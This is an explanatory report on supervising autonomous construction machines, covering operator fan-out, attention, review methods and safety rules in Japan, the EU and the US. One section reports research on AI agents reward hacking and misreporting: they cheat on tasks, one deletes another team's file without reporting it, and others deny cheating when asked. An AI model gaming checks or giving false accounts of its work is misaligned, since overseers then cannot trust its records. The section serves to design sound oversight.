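On a real site, several robots can need help at the same time. Suppose a roller loses its satellite position just as an excavator uncovers an unmarked pipe, and both stop. The roller needs one minute of help and the excavator needs five. If the supervisor helps the roller first, the roller stands still for one minute and the excavator for six, for a total of seven minutes. In the opposite order, the total is 11 minutes. Taking the shorter job first reduces the total idle time, but if the pipe is leaking into the trench, the excavator should come first. The supervisor has to find out what each robot needs before choosing,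 which also takes time.

The table shows how often robots would compete for the supervisor's help if each needed it at random times, after working for an average of 12 minutes, and help took an average of three minutes. In this scenario, robots stand still while they wait for help and while they receive it.

| Robots per supervisor | Average number working | Share of time that two or more need help | Average wait for help |
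|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 21% | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 55% | 3.7 minutes |
| 7 | 3.7 | 83% | 7.4 minutes |

Going from five robots to seven adds only half a robot's worth of work and doubles the wait. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same levelling-off and suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to choose from and more to remember.

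Researchers disagree about whether the fan-out formula overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to find that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The limit depended on how much the help times varied and on the order in which the person served the robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate. They attribute this to the difference between how long a robot can work alone and how long a person thinks it can. A supervisor who checks the example robot every five minutes, although it could run for 12, has a fan-out of only 2.7. The 2025 finding is the safer guide for staffing a site because it allows for human misjudgement.

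Fan-out also excludes the work of spotting problems that no robot has detected. A supervisor who looks at five screens in turn, for two seconds each, leaves every robot unwatched for eight seconds at a time. A truck at 20 km/h travels 44 metres in those eight seconds, and it could travel a kilometre while the supervisor spends three minutes helping another robot.

### Three rollers on a runway, fourteen machines on a dam

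One operator supervises three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico, Raczon (2026) reported in September in *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*. Rolling suits this arrangement because the machines repeat the same passes over open, level ground.

The operation at Naruse Dam is larger and more remote. The contractor Kajima leads the joint venture building the dam, next to the quarry where Taisei has run its self-driving truck. According to an MLIT briefing for fiscal 2024, three controllers at a test field in Kanagawa Prefecture, 400 kilometres from the dam, direct 14 machines day and night. The dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers carry, spread and compact a mixture of cement, sand and gravel.

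That is 4.7 machines per controller if all three people work at the same time, and more if they work in shifts. The briefing doesn't specify whether they work in shifts or how often the machines need help. Under the formula, a fan-out of 4.7 requires each machine to run alone for at least 3.7 times as long as it takes to help it. If helping takes three minutes, that is only 11 minutes.

The staffing figure therefore depends on a controlled site but not on very capable machines. Kajima's machines use one another's positions to avoid collisions, and they have their own obstacle sensors and emergency stops. The ministry's trial sites also use barricades to close off the areas where unmanned machines work. A controller there doesn't have to be the first to notice that two machines are too close. On a site shared with workers on foot, the same person might not be able to watch even three machines.

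### Two experiments on dividing the work

A robot that does more by itself should leave its supervisor more attention for other things. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 people aged 21 to 29. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and used a simulated arm to move Moon rocks onto a platform, three in each trial.

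In one mode, participants steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock, the software highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked up the rock by itself. Participants chose where to put it the same way. The target was either the whole platform, 30 centimetres wide, or a 10-centimetre square. In some trials, participants also had to acknowledge a routine audio message, or tell an oxygen alarm from a temperature alarm and press the matching button.

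| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and automatic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 48 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Average error with the small target | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |
| Rocks placed within the small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |
| Workload reported by participants, from 0 to 100 | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Average response to an emergency alarm | 1.67 seconds | 1.54 seconds |

The automatic arm was much faster, and the extra task affected its users less. When people used the whole platform, emergency alarms slowed joystick users by an average of 20% and users of the automatic arm by 7%. The difference in response times was not statistically significant. But with the small target, twice as many rocks missed when the arm worked automatically.

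Chen and colleagues, who built the two-armed robot for façade work, found in November that automation improved precise work. Ten novices completed 100 trials of each task by full remote control and another 100 with shared control, in which the robot handled precise steps such as alignment. The robot also did each task 100 times on its own.

| Task | Full remote control | Shared control | Robot alone |
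|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% succeeded | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Driving a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The team measured workload only for drilling. Participants rated it at 61.7 out of 100 with full remote control and 32.9 with shared control. Holes were an average of 36 millimetres from the mark with remote control, 23 with shared control and 15 with the robot alone. These averages cover only the successful trials, so they make remote control, which failed most often, look better than it was.

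The two studies differ on precision, probably because the robots got their targets in different ways. The lunar arm released the rock above the point the participant had looked at, which eye tracking locates slightly inaccurately. The façade robot used a camera to correct its aim as it approached. A supervisor can safely leave precise work to a robot that measures and corrects its own error, but should keep control of the final adjustment if the robot only follows the supervisor's pointing.

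No participant in either experiment had to supervise several robots, and neither experiment included a long signal delay. The participants were also beginners, and experienced operators might have done better by hand.

### Why attention fails

A supervisor whose robots rarely need help may have too little to do and suffer a loss of vigilance, which is a decline in the ability to notice rare events during a long watch. The lunar experiment can't measure this decline because each trial lasted only about one to two and a half minutes, and in the trials with alerts, one sounded every 8 to 15 seconds. Someone who hears an alarm they expect can respond in about a second and a half, but a supervisor who has watched an excavator dig safely for three hours may take far longer to notice a silent crack in the trench wall.

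Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence, including treating the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. He and colleagues recorded a change in behaviour that could contribute to it. Joystick users spent 32% of their looking time on the gripper, but with the automatic arm this fell to 8%, and people looked more at the platform. This is sensible while the arm works properly, but it means fewer people would be looking at the gripper if a rock began to slip. The experiment didn't test how people respond to a failing arm.

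The same bias can affect reviews at phase gates. If one scan in 200 contains a defect, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers almost never experience being wrong, so a few quick approvals can become a habit.

People also need time to recover situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who switches from a roller to a stopped excavator has to work out where it is, what is behind it and why it stopped. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and consider it probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Software that chooses which robot the supervisor should help next can save time, but it may slow context acquisition because the supervisor doesn't know the reason for the choice.

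A contractor can shorten the recovery by including more than a live picture in the request for help, such as the reason for the stop, a map of the machine's surroundings and the last 30 seconds of video. The robot should hold still until the supervisor has looked at this information.

Giving supervisors some of the work might help them stay alert. In a separate drilling test, Chen and colleagues had people take over more and more of the steps. The robot alone succeeded in 96% of attempts. Success fell to 88% when people chose the target and made the rough approach, and to 72% when they also did the fine alignment. Leaving target selection to the supervisor would therefore reduce success fairly little and give them a regular reason to look at the site. Whether it would keep them alert through a whole shift is untested.

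### What cameras and sensors miss

Even an attentive supervisor can't see what is outside the camera's view. Chen and colleagues covered part of the view during drilling. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 91% of attempts with a quarter of the view covered, 56% with half covered and 33% with three-quarters covered. Under shared control, the success rate fell only from 81% to 73%, because the operator could reinterpret the scene and correct the aim. When the robot's own arm blocked the camera, its success rate fell to 47%.

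A camera on a mast can show areas that cameras mounted on a machine miss. One comment in MLIT's consultation with developers called overview cameras essential for monitoring the working area, and another recommended a resolution of at least two megapixels. A typical two-megapixel image is 1,920 pixels wide, so if it shows a strip of ground 60 metres wide, each pixel covers about three centimetres. A person half a metre wide would fill 16 pixels, enough to notice, but a five-millimetre crack would be invisible, so the camera used to protect people can't also provide the evidence for a phase gate.

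A sensor can be wrong without any visible sign. For example, a faulty height sensor can let a printing robot's wall drift from the design. A fixed mark of known height would reveal the error if the robot measured it at the start and end of each shift. A second sensor helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Two satellite receivers that use the same faulty correction signal will give the same wrong position.

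Chen and colleagues measured the holes their robot drilled by hand, using a ruler, a digital caliper and an angle gauge. The robot was supposed to stop drilling when its depth camera read 50 millimetres. Under normal conditions the holes averaged 52 millimetres, but when other objects moved through the workspace, they averaged 46. A log that recorded only "target depth reached" could look the same in both cases.

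The definition of success shows another weakness of simple records. Any measurable hole counted as a success if the drill didn't jam, trigger a safety stop or run out of time. The successful holes made by remote control averaged only 31 millimetres deep, so many passed although they were far too shallow for the design. A reviewer should ask for the measured depth as well as the pass or fail result.

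Buried work is harder to check, because the reviewer has to either rely on evidence from before the robot covered it or cut into it afterwards. Random tests work well for widespread faults. If 5% of a compacted layer is too loose, 59 tests at random places have a 95% chance of hitting at least one loose spot, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. But if only one patch in 1,000 is bad, 59 tests have only a 6% chance of finding it. Random tests can reveal a roller that has been vibrating too weakly all week, but they can't be relied on to find one leaking pipe joint, so someone has to test every joint before the trench is filled.

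### When the system under review writes the record

A robot's software often produces the scans, logs and reports that a reviewer relies on. A fixed program can record a false result because of a fault. An AI model that plans its own work might also find a way to pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported 4.1% for two Anthropic models.

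These were software agents, not construction robots. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A reviewer would face the same problem with a robot that met its digging target by cutting through someone else's cable and left this out of its log.

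The percentages can't be applied to a building site, because cheating depends on the task and the opportunities it offers. But their wide range shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. Even the lowest rate, if it carried over to construction, would mean four false records in every 500, which is too many to leave the records unchecked.

Asking the system whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's own account, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

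How people set up the check also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 software agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one.

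For a construction robot controlled by such a model, this is another reason to choose the test places only after the work is finished, and a reason to keep rejected shortcuts out of any record that a fleet of robots shares. The most direct protection is for another organisation to own the measuring instruments and send their readings straight to the reviewer, so that the robot's software can't edit them.

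### Testing the reviewer

Seeded faults are known defects inserted to test whether a reviewer notices them. A quality manager could add a crack to a copy of an old scan and mix it in with the day's real scans. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 seeded faults, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Even the low end is above the 44% detection rate at which the gate in the foundation example paid for itself, so that gate would be worth keeping.

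The method also lets reviewers see defects more often, which gives them a reason to keep looking. It works only if the seeded faults resemble real ones. A reviewer may learn to spot the editing instead of the crack, and nobody can seed a type of defect they haven't thought of. The manager also needs a separate list of the seeded faults, so that a robot doesn't dig up good concrete because of a fake crack. The risks are greater in live supervision, because a false hazard on one screen could distract the supervisor from a real one on another. Such tests should take place in quiet periods, with a second person watching the site.

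Researchers test AI agents in a similar way. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. A contractor could adapt the idea by making one inspection step easy to skip and using a hidden sensor to record whether the robot skipped it. Unlike a seeded crack, which tests the person reading the robot's record, this would test whether the record is honest.

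A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, provided that they don't miss the same things. If two people each find 80% of defects and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 96%. But if a tenth of all defects lie outside every camera's view, the same two people looking at the same pictures would find only about 89%, and a third reviewer could not raise the total above 90%. Another camera angle or a few physical tests would then help more than another reviewer.

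The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence where possible, and should reach a decision before seeing the first reviewer's. Comparing their lists can then give an estimate of how many defects both missed. If one reviewer finds 16 defects, the other finds 12 and eight appear on both lists, they have found 20 different defects. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 16, which suggests that the 12 are also about half of the total. The total would then be about 24, with four still undiscovered. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of defect, the real number is higher.

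An AI system could act as one of the reviewers, since its attention doesn't lapse after 200 good scans. It should use a different model from the robot's, because the same model might repeat the robot's mistakes. The human reviewer should judge the work before seeing the AI's approval, because seeing it first would encourage the automation bias that a second opinion is supposed to correct.

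## What do present rules require of the people in charge?

Suppose a supervisor is watching a self-driving dump truck on a site 500 kilometres away when the video goes blank. The truck still receives commands and its heartbeat signal, so it keeps driving. At 10 km/h, it travels 83 metres in the 30 seconds the supervisor spends trying to restore the video. Countries have different rules on whether the truck should already have stopped and who should have arranged that.

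### Where people may go on a Japanese site

*自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024) is the first edition of the safety rules for autonomous construction from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (国土交通省, MLIT). The ministry suggests that contractors also apply them to remote-controlled machines as far as they fit. The rules begin with the site, which the contractor divides into areas as needed.

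| Area | Autonomous machines | Crewed machines | People on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned area | Work here | Normally keep out | Normally keep out |
| Restricted area, around the unmanned area | Enter only if something goes wrong | Normally keep out | Normally keep out |
| Transfer zone, on the boundary | May load or unload | May enter briefly, with the operator staying in the cab | Keep out |
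| Manned area | Normally keep out | Work here | May work here |

The restricted area is a buffer within which a machine should stop even if it does something unexpected. According to MLIT's 2023 guideline for field trials, the forerunner of the rules, contractors need this buffer because neither a sensor nor a person watching can stop a machine in time if someone is standing right beside the unmanned area when the machine leaves it.

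The rules don't specify a width for the buffer. In the field trials, the team with a self-driving mower and one of the roller teams each kept a two-metre strip. That would be far too narrow for the haul truck in the earlier calculation, which needed about 18 metres. A contractor may leave the buffer out if strong fences, obstacles or the terrain would physically hold the machine in. Traffic cones would not, and the 2023 guideline warns that a weak fence will not stop a large machine either.

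Crewed and autonomous machines may meet in the transfer zone, for example when a driver brings a truck to collect soil. Staying in the cab keeps the driver from being run over, though it gives less protection from a badly aimed bucket. If the contractor moves any boundary as work advances, everyone involved has to know beforehand where and when it will move.

### What a contractor must do, and what is only desirable

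The rules use "must" for some measures and "desirable" for others. For a few, it is only desirable to consider whether the measure is needed.

| Measure | Strength |
|---|---|
| An emergency stop on the autonomous machine | Must |
| An automatic stop if the machine loses communication with the system managing it | Must |
| A check of the machine's surroundings before releasing it from that stop | Must |
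| Lamps showing the machine's state | Must, unless people can't physically get in and the state is visible another way |
| Instant contact between the people involved, for example by two-way radio | Must |
| Watching the area | Desirable |
| More than one kind of emergency stop | Desirable |
| A separate radio line for the remote stop | Desirable to consider |
| Detection of people and obstacles by the machine | Desirable to consider |

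MLIT drafted the rules from measures that several of the 17 field-trial teams shared, but how common a measure was did not determine whether the ministry made it compulsory. According to MLIT's summary, 16 teams watched the area and only a handful reported a voice link, yet the rules require the voice link and list watching the area as merely desirable.

A contractor who watches the unmanned area must appoint a monitor responsible for doing so. The next clause, on staffing, calls for operators, monitors and maintenance staff for the machines and systems, each with a defined role. A contractor would therefore have trouble justifying having no monitor, even though the first clause requires one only if the area is watched.

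The rules use their weakest wording for the separate radio line, although a remote stop depends on it when the main link fails. In comments that MLIT collected in fiscal 2024, one developer called for the emergency stop to use a different method of communication from the control signals. Another asked for a stop device that a monitor could use from a distance.

The rules set no time limit for the automatic stop. To comply, the machine must stand still with its brakes on or in a similar state, but its engine may keep running. In the field trials, systems waited from less than a tenth of a second to about five seconds before reacting to a lost link, and users could set one system to wait as long as ten. A truck at 20 km/h travels half a metre in the shortest of those times and 56 metres in ten seconds. One team tested a two-second wait and concluded that half a second would be better.

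Once the link returns, the machine may not move again until someone confirms that its surroundings are safe. This check could have kept the haul trucks in Western Australia from driving off as people boarded. The rules don't specify who must do the check or whether a camera is good enough.

"Must" is less binding in these rules than in a statute. MLIT describes the rules as a reference for contractors planning safety measures, and a contractor may replace any measure with another that reduces the risk as much. According to its March 2026 briefing, the ministry intends to include the rules in its project specifications, which would make them contractually binding.

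These rules do not fully cover the truck with the blank screen. The automatic stop applies when communication between the machine and its management system is cut, and this truck is still receiving commands. The truck must have an emergency stop, and the supervisor can press it, but no clause obliges them to. The contractor has not clearly broken a rule by letting the truck run unwatched, since the rules describe watching only as desirable.

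The contractor's own plan can close the gap. It must already cover what people do when a machine develops a fault, and it could treat loss of the camera picture as a fault that requires a stop. The contractor would then also need a restart procedure. Nobody can check a truck's surroundings on a blank screen, so either the camera must be working again or someone must go and look before the truck restarts.

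The Japan Crane Association has its own guideline for remotely operated tower cranes, which covers the operator's view and delayed and lost communication, according to a labour ministry summary of evidence from the industry.

### Four trial sites and a second version

In fiscal 2024 MLIT tried the rules on four of its own projects. Two were the Kajima and Taisei operations at Naruse Dam. At the third, a water tunnel at Ishioka, an autonomous excavator loaded soil into crewed trucks. At the fourth, on the volcano Mount Asama, a crewed excavator loaded an autonomous carrier. So on at least two of the sites, people and robots had to meet at the loading point.

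The contractors answered a questionnaire and gave interviews, and officials visited some of the sites. According to MLIT, the contractors had divided the ground into areas and posted what the lamps meant on a noticeboard. When communication failed, the machines stopped with their engines running. The contractors had carried out risk assessments and updated them when the work changed.

These answers are good evidence that experienced contractors can follow the rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules prevent accidents, because the contractors were describing their own sites and the published answers include no counts of lost links, emergency stops or people found in the wrong area.

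The trial exposed one weakness in Version 1.0, which was that its step-by-step risk assessment focused mainly on the building site, and a contractor can't easily assess a hazard inside another company's software. Version 1.0 already called for makers to reduce the risks of their machines. Version 2.0, which went before the ministry's council in draft in March 2025, adds an assessment by the maker at the design stage. The maker defines the limits of the machine's use, identifies the hazards and estimates the risk of each. It then removes what it can by design, adds protective devices, and tells the contractor what risk remains (the residual risk).

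For the truck, the maker would have to consider what happens if the video fails while commands still get through. It could tie the heartbeat to the video so that the truck stops by itself when the video fails. Otherwise, it would have to warn the contractor that the truck keeps driving. Version 2.0 helps only if the maker thinks of this failure, though the maker is the party most likely to think of it.

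The rules still do not cover sites where people and robots share space. In MLIT's March 2026 briefing, category 2 is automated work in separate areas, which the rules cover, and category 3 is work in shared space, for which safety rules are still "to be considered". The 2023 guideline included a designated mixed area that crewed machines could enter, but Version 1.0 kept only the transfer zone.

Japan's labour law has a wider gap. According to MLIT, it contains no duties or skill requirements written for remote or AI-driven machines, and some companies hesitate to use such machines as a result. Under a cabinet plan of June 2025, the labour ministry was to convene experts and then write such duties into law. The experts have met about once a month since November 2025. Their interim report of 29 June 2026 sorts unmanned machines into four cases by their surroundings and how they are controlled.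 It also discusses the mixing of people and machines, and who should bear the duties.

### Europe's supervisory function

The EU's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive, which deals with remote control by a driver. It requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically, where safety requires it, if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. This rule is poorly suited to a truck that drives itself and still receives the signal.

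The European regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it ensures its own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising the machine. The supervisory function is a device through which that person receives information and alerts, and can order the machine only to stop, start or move to a safe position. Supervision doesn't have to be continuous, so the supervisor, unlike a driver, may look away.

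While the supervisory function is active, the machine must give the supervisor a full and accurate view of how it is operating, where it is moving and whether it is safely positioned, and alert them to present or impending danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

This comes closest to requiring the truck to stop. A maker could reasonably decide that a supervisor with a blank screen lacks a full and accurate view, treat the function as inactive and halt the truck. But because the regulation doesn't mention video, another maker could argue that "view" means information of any kind, and that a map showing the truck's position and the readings from its sensors is enough.

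One clause could reduce safety. The supervisor may use the remote orders only when able to see the working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are working. This restriction makes sense for starting or moving a truck, but if applied literally to stopping, it would disable the supervisor's stop control as soon as the screen went blank. Makers should keep the stop available at all times and block only the orders that set the machine in motion.

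The EU also differs from Japan on sites that people and autonomous machines share. In the EU, an autonomous machine may work either in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or with equipment that detects people, animals and obstacles nearby. The second option permits shared sites, which Japan has yet to regulate. It also makes the detector far more important than in Japan, where considering one is desirable but not required.

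### Does Article 14 reach an excavator?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, resist automation bias, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

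An excavator's AI would count as high-risk under the original Act if it were a safety component of the machine, such as the software that detects people, and if the machine or component needed an assessment by an independent body. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. This clearly includes a detector that keeps learning on site, but it is debatable whether it includes one that the maker trained once and then froze. Software that only plans the digging, with a separate conventional system handling safety, would probably not count as high-risk.

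These duties were due to apply to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028 and not to apply the Act directly to machinery. The Commission would instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. Article 14 would then not directly bind the maker of an autonomous excavator, though the Commission's requirements could include similar duties.

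Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, so even if it applied in full, it wouldn't require the truck to stop when the supervisor loses the picture. A supervisor who still has the stop button can interrupt the machine. The article would help more against a design that left the supervisor unaware that the picture was old.

### Mining codes and American law

ISO 17757 is an international standard for autonomous earthmoving and mining machines. The 2019 edition covers the whole system, including brakes, positioning, obstacle detection, communication and the supervisor's equipment, and confines the machines to an operating zone with controlled access. A separate standard, ISO 15817, covers pure remote control. ISO 17757 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it relies heavily on the maker's risk assessment.

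Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining, issued in 2015, takes a similar approach. It covers planning, access control, communication failures and emergencies, but leaves mine operators to choose measures for their own site. It was written for mines, where operators can keep strangers out and train everyone who enters, so a contractor building a road through a town can't simply copy it.

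Under both texts, what happens to the truck depends on whether somebody decided in advance that safety relies on the video. At many mines it doesn't, because the control room follows the trucks on a map and each truck detects obstacles for itself. A supervisor there could lose every camera without creating a new danger. On a construction site where the camera is the only way to spot a hiker, the same assessment should lead to an automatic stop.

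US federal construction safety rules have no chapter on autonomous machines and are written for machines with drivers. Earthmoving equipment with an obstructed view to the rear may reverse only with a working alarm or when an employee signals that it is safe (29 CFR 1926.602). When equipment works beside an excavation and its operator lacks "a clear and direct view" of the edge, the employer must use a warning system such as barricades, signals or stop logs (29 CFR 1926.651). A supervisor 500 kilometres away never has a direct view, so on a plain reading the site needs such a warning system even with working video.

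Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm their employees. This duty could cover a contractor who knew that a truck kept driving without video while employees worked nearby, but it would do little to protect a stranger on a site with no employees. Similarly, employers must have a competent person inspect an excavation every day only where they can reasonably expect employees to be exposed. American law therefore requires the least of contractors on sites where robots work alone. It doesn't require an unmanned excavator to have a remote stop, a monitor or a response to a lost link.

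| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must the truck stop when only the video fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's safety rules | Ministry guidance | No, unless the contractor's plan requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Arguably yes, if a lost picture makes the supervisory function inactive |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Not yet applicable to AI in products | No, but people must be able to stop it |
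| ISO 17757 | Voluntary standard | Depends on the maker's risk assessment |
| Western Australia's code | Guidance for mines | Depends on the mine's risk assessment |
| US construction rules | Binding on employers | No specific rule |

### Who answers for the blank screen?

Japan's rules start from the premise that the contractor bears primary responsibility for the site. One field-trial team told MLIT that the contractor bears all responsibility on site. But the rules also give duties to makers, sellers and users (the people who operate the machines), and one company may hold several of these roles.

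The maker has to reduce the machine's risks to a tolerable level and explain the risks that remain. The seller passes that information on. The contractor decides whether the machine suits the site, writes the plan, trains people and keeps checking that the machine is in safe condition. The user has to read the safety information and follow it when operating the machine. The seller and contractor need the maker's permission to alter a machine or its program in a way that weakens the maker's protection.

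Suppose the truck hits a parked car during the half-minute without video. If the maker knew the truck would keep driving and didn't say so, the maker bears much of the fault. If the manual included a warning and the contractor's plan ignored it, the contractor is at fault. The supervisor is at fault if the plan required an immediate stop and they tried to fix the screen first. It makes little sense to blame a supervisor who had no such instruction and was looking after five machines, because somebody else decided how many screens one person would watch and what would happen when one failed. Japan's rules call the human monitor "responsible" for watching, and a contractor could misuse that word to shift its own responsibility onto the least powerful person involved.

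European law places more responsibility on the manufacturer, who must show that a machine meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements before selling it. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part the modification affects. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protection. A contractor who fitted a self-driving kit like those on Bedrock's excavators to its own excavator could therefore legally count as a manufacturer. In the United States, workplace rules bind the employer, and a manufacturer's main legal risk is a lawsuit after an accident.

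### Detailed rules or a fresh assessment for each site?

Before MLIT issued its rules, each contractor had to explain its safety measures to the local labour inspectors and win their acceptance, according to MLIT. Contractors had no benchmark for how much protection was enough and had to start afresh at every site, so talks dragged on and safety varied. Applying the rules for crewed machines could instead force contractors to take unnecessary precautions for a driver when no one was on board. Small regional firms stand to gain most from a standard list, since few of them employ anyone who can analyse a robot's failures.

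The case for site-specific assessment is that construction sites differ far more than factories do. Moteki and colleagues note that conditions vary between sites and change daily with the weather, which is why safety has depended so much on operators' judgement. MLIT accepts that it could never list every measure for every condition. In its trials, some teams marked out unmanned areas of 20 by 20 metres and others 50 by 50, for different machines doing different work. A fixed size would therefore fail, so the rules require only "sufficient" area. Some developers also asked the ministry to specify what a safety system must achieve and leave the choice of equipment to them.

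Japan's compromise is a standard list of measures from which a contractor may depart if another measure reduces the risk equally. The rules do not assign anyone to judge whether the substitute is equal, and the contractor who proposes it is usually the one who saves money. An independent reviewer could make that judgment, as at a phase gate.

The two approaches suit different hazards. The width of a buffer depends on the machine's speed, the slope and the mud, so the contractor has to work it out on site. A frozen picture is much the same problem on a beach in Komatsu as on a dam in Akita, so there is no benefit in every contractor discovering it separately. A short rule could treat losing the view as losing communication whenever a machine relies on a person watching for safety. The contractor would still have to choose the timeout and decide who goes out to look before the truck moves again.
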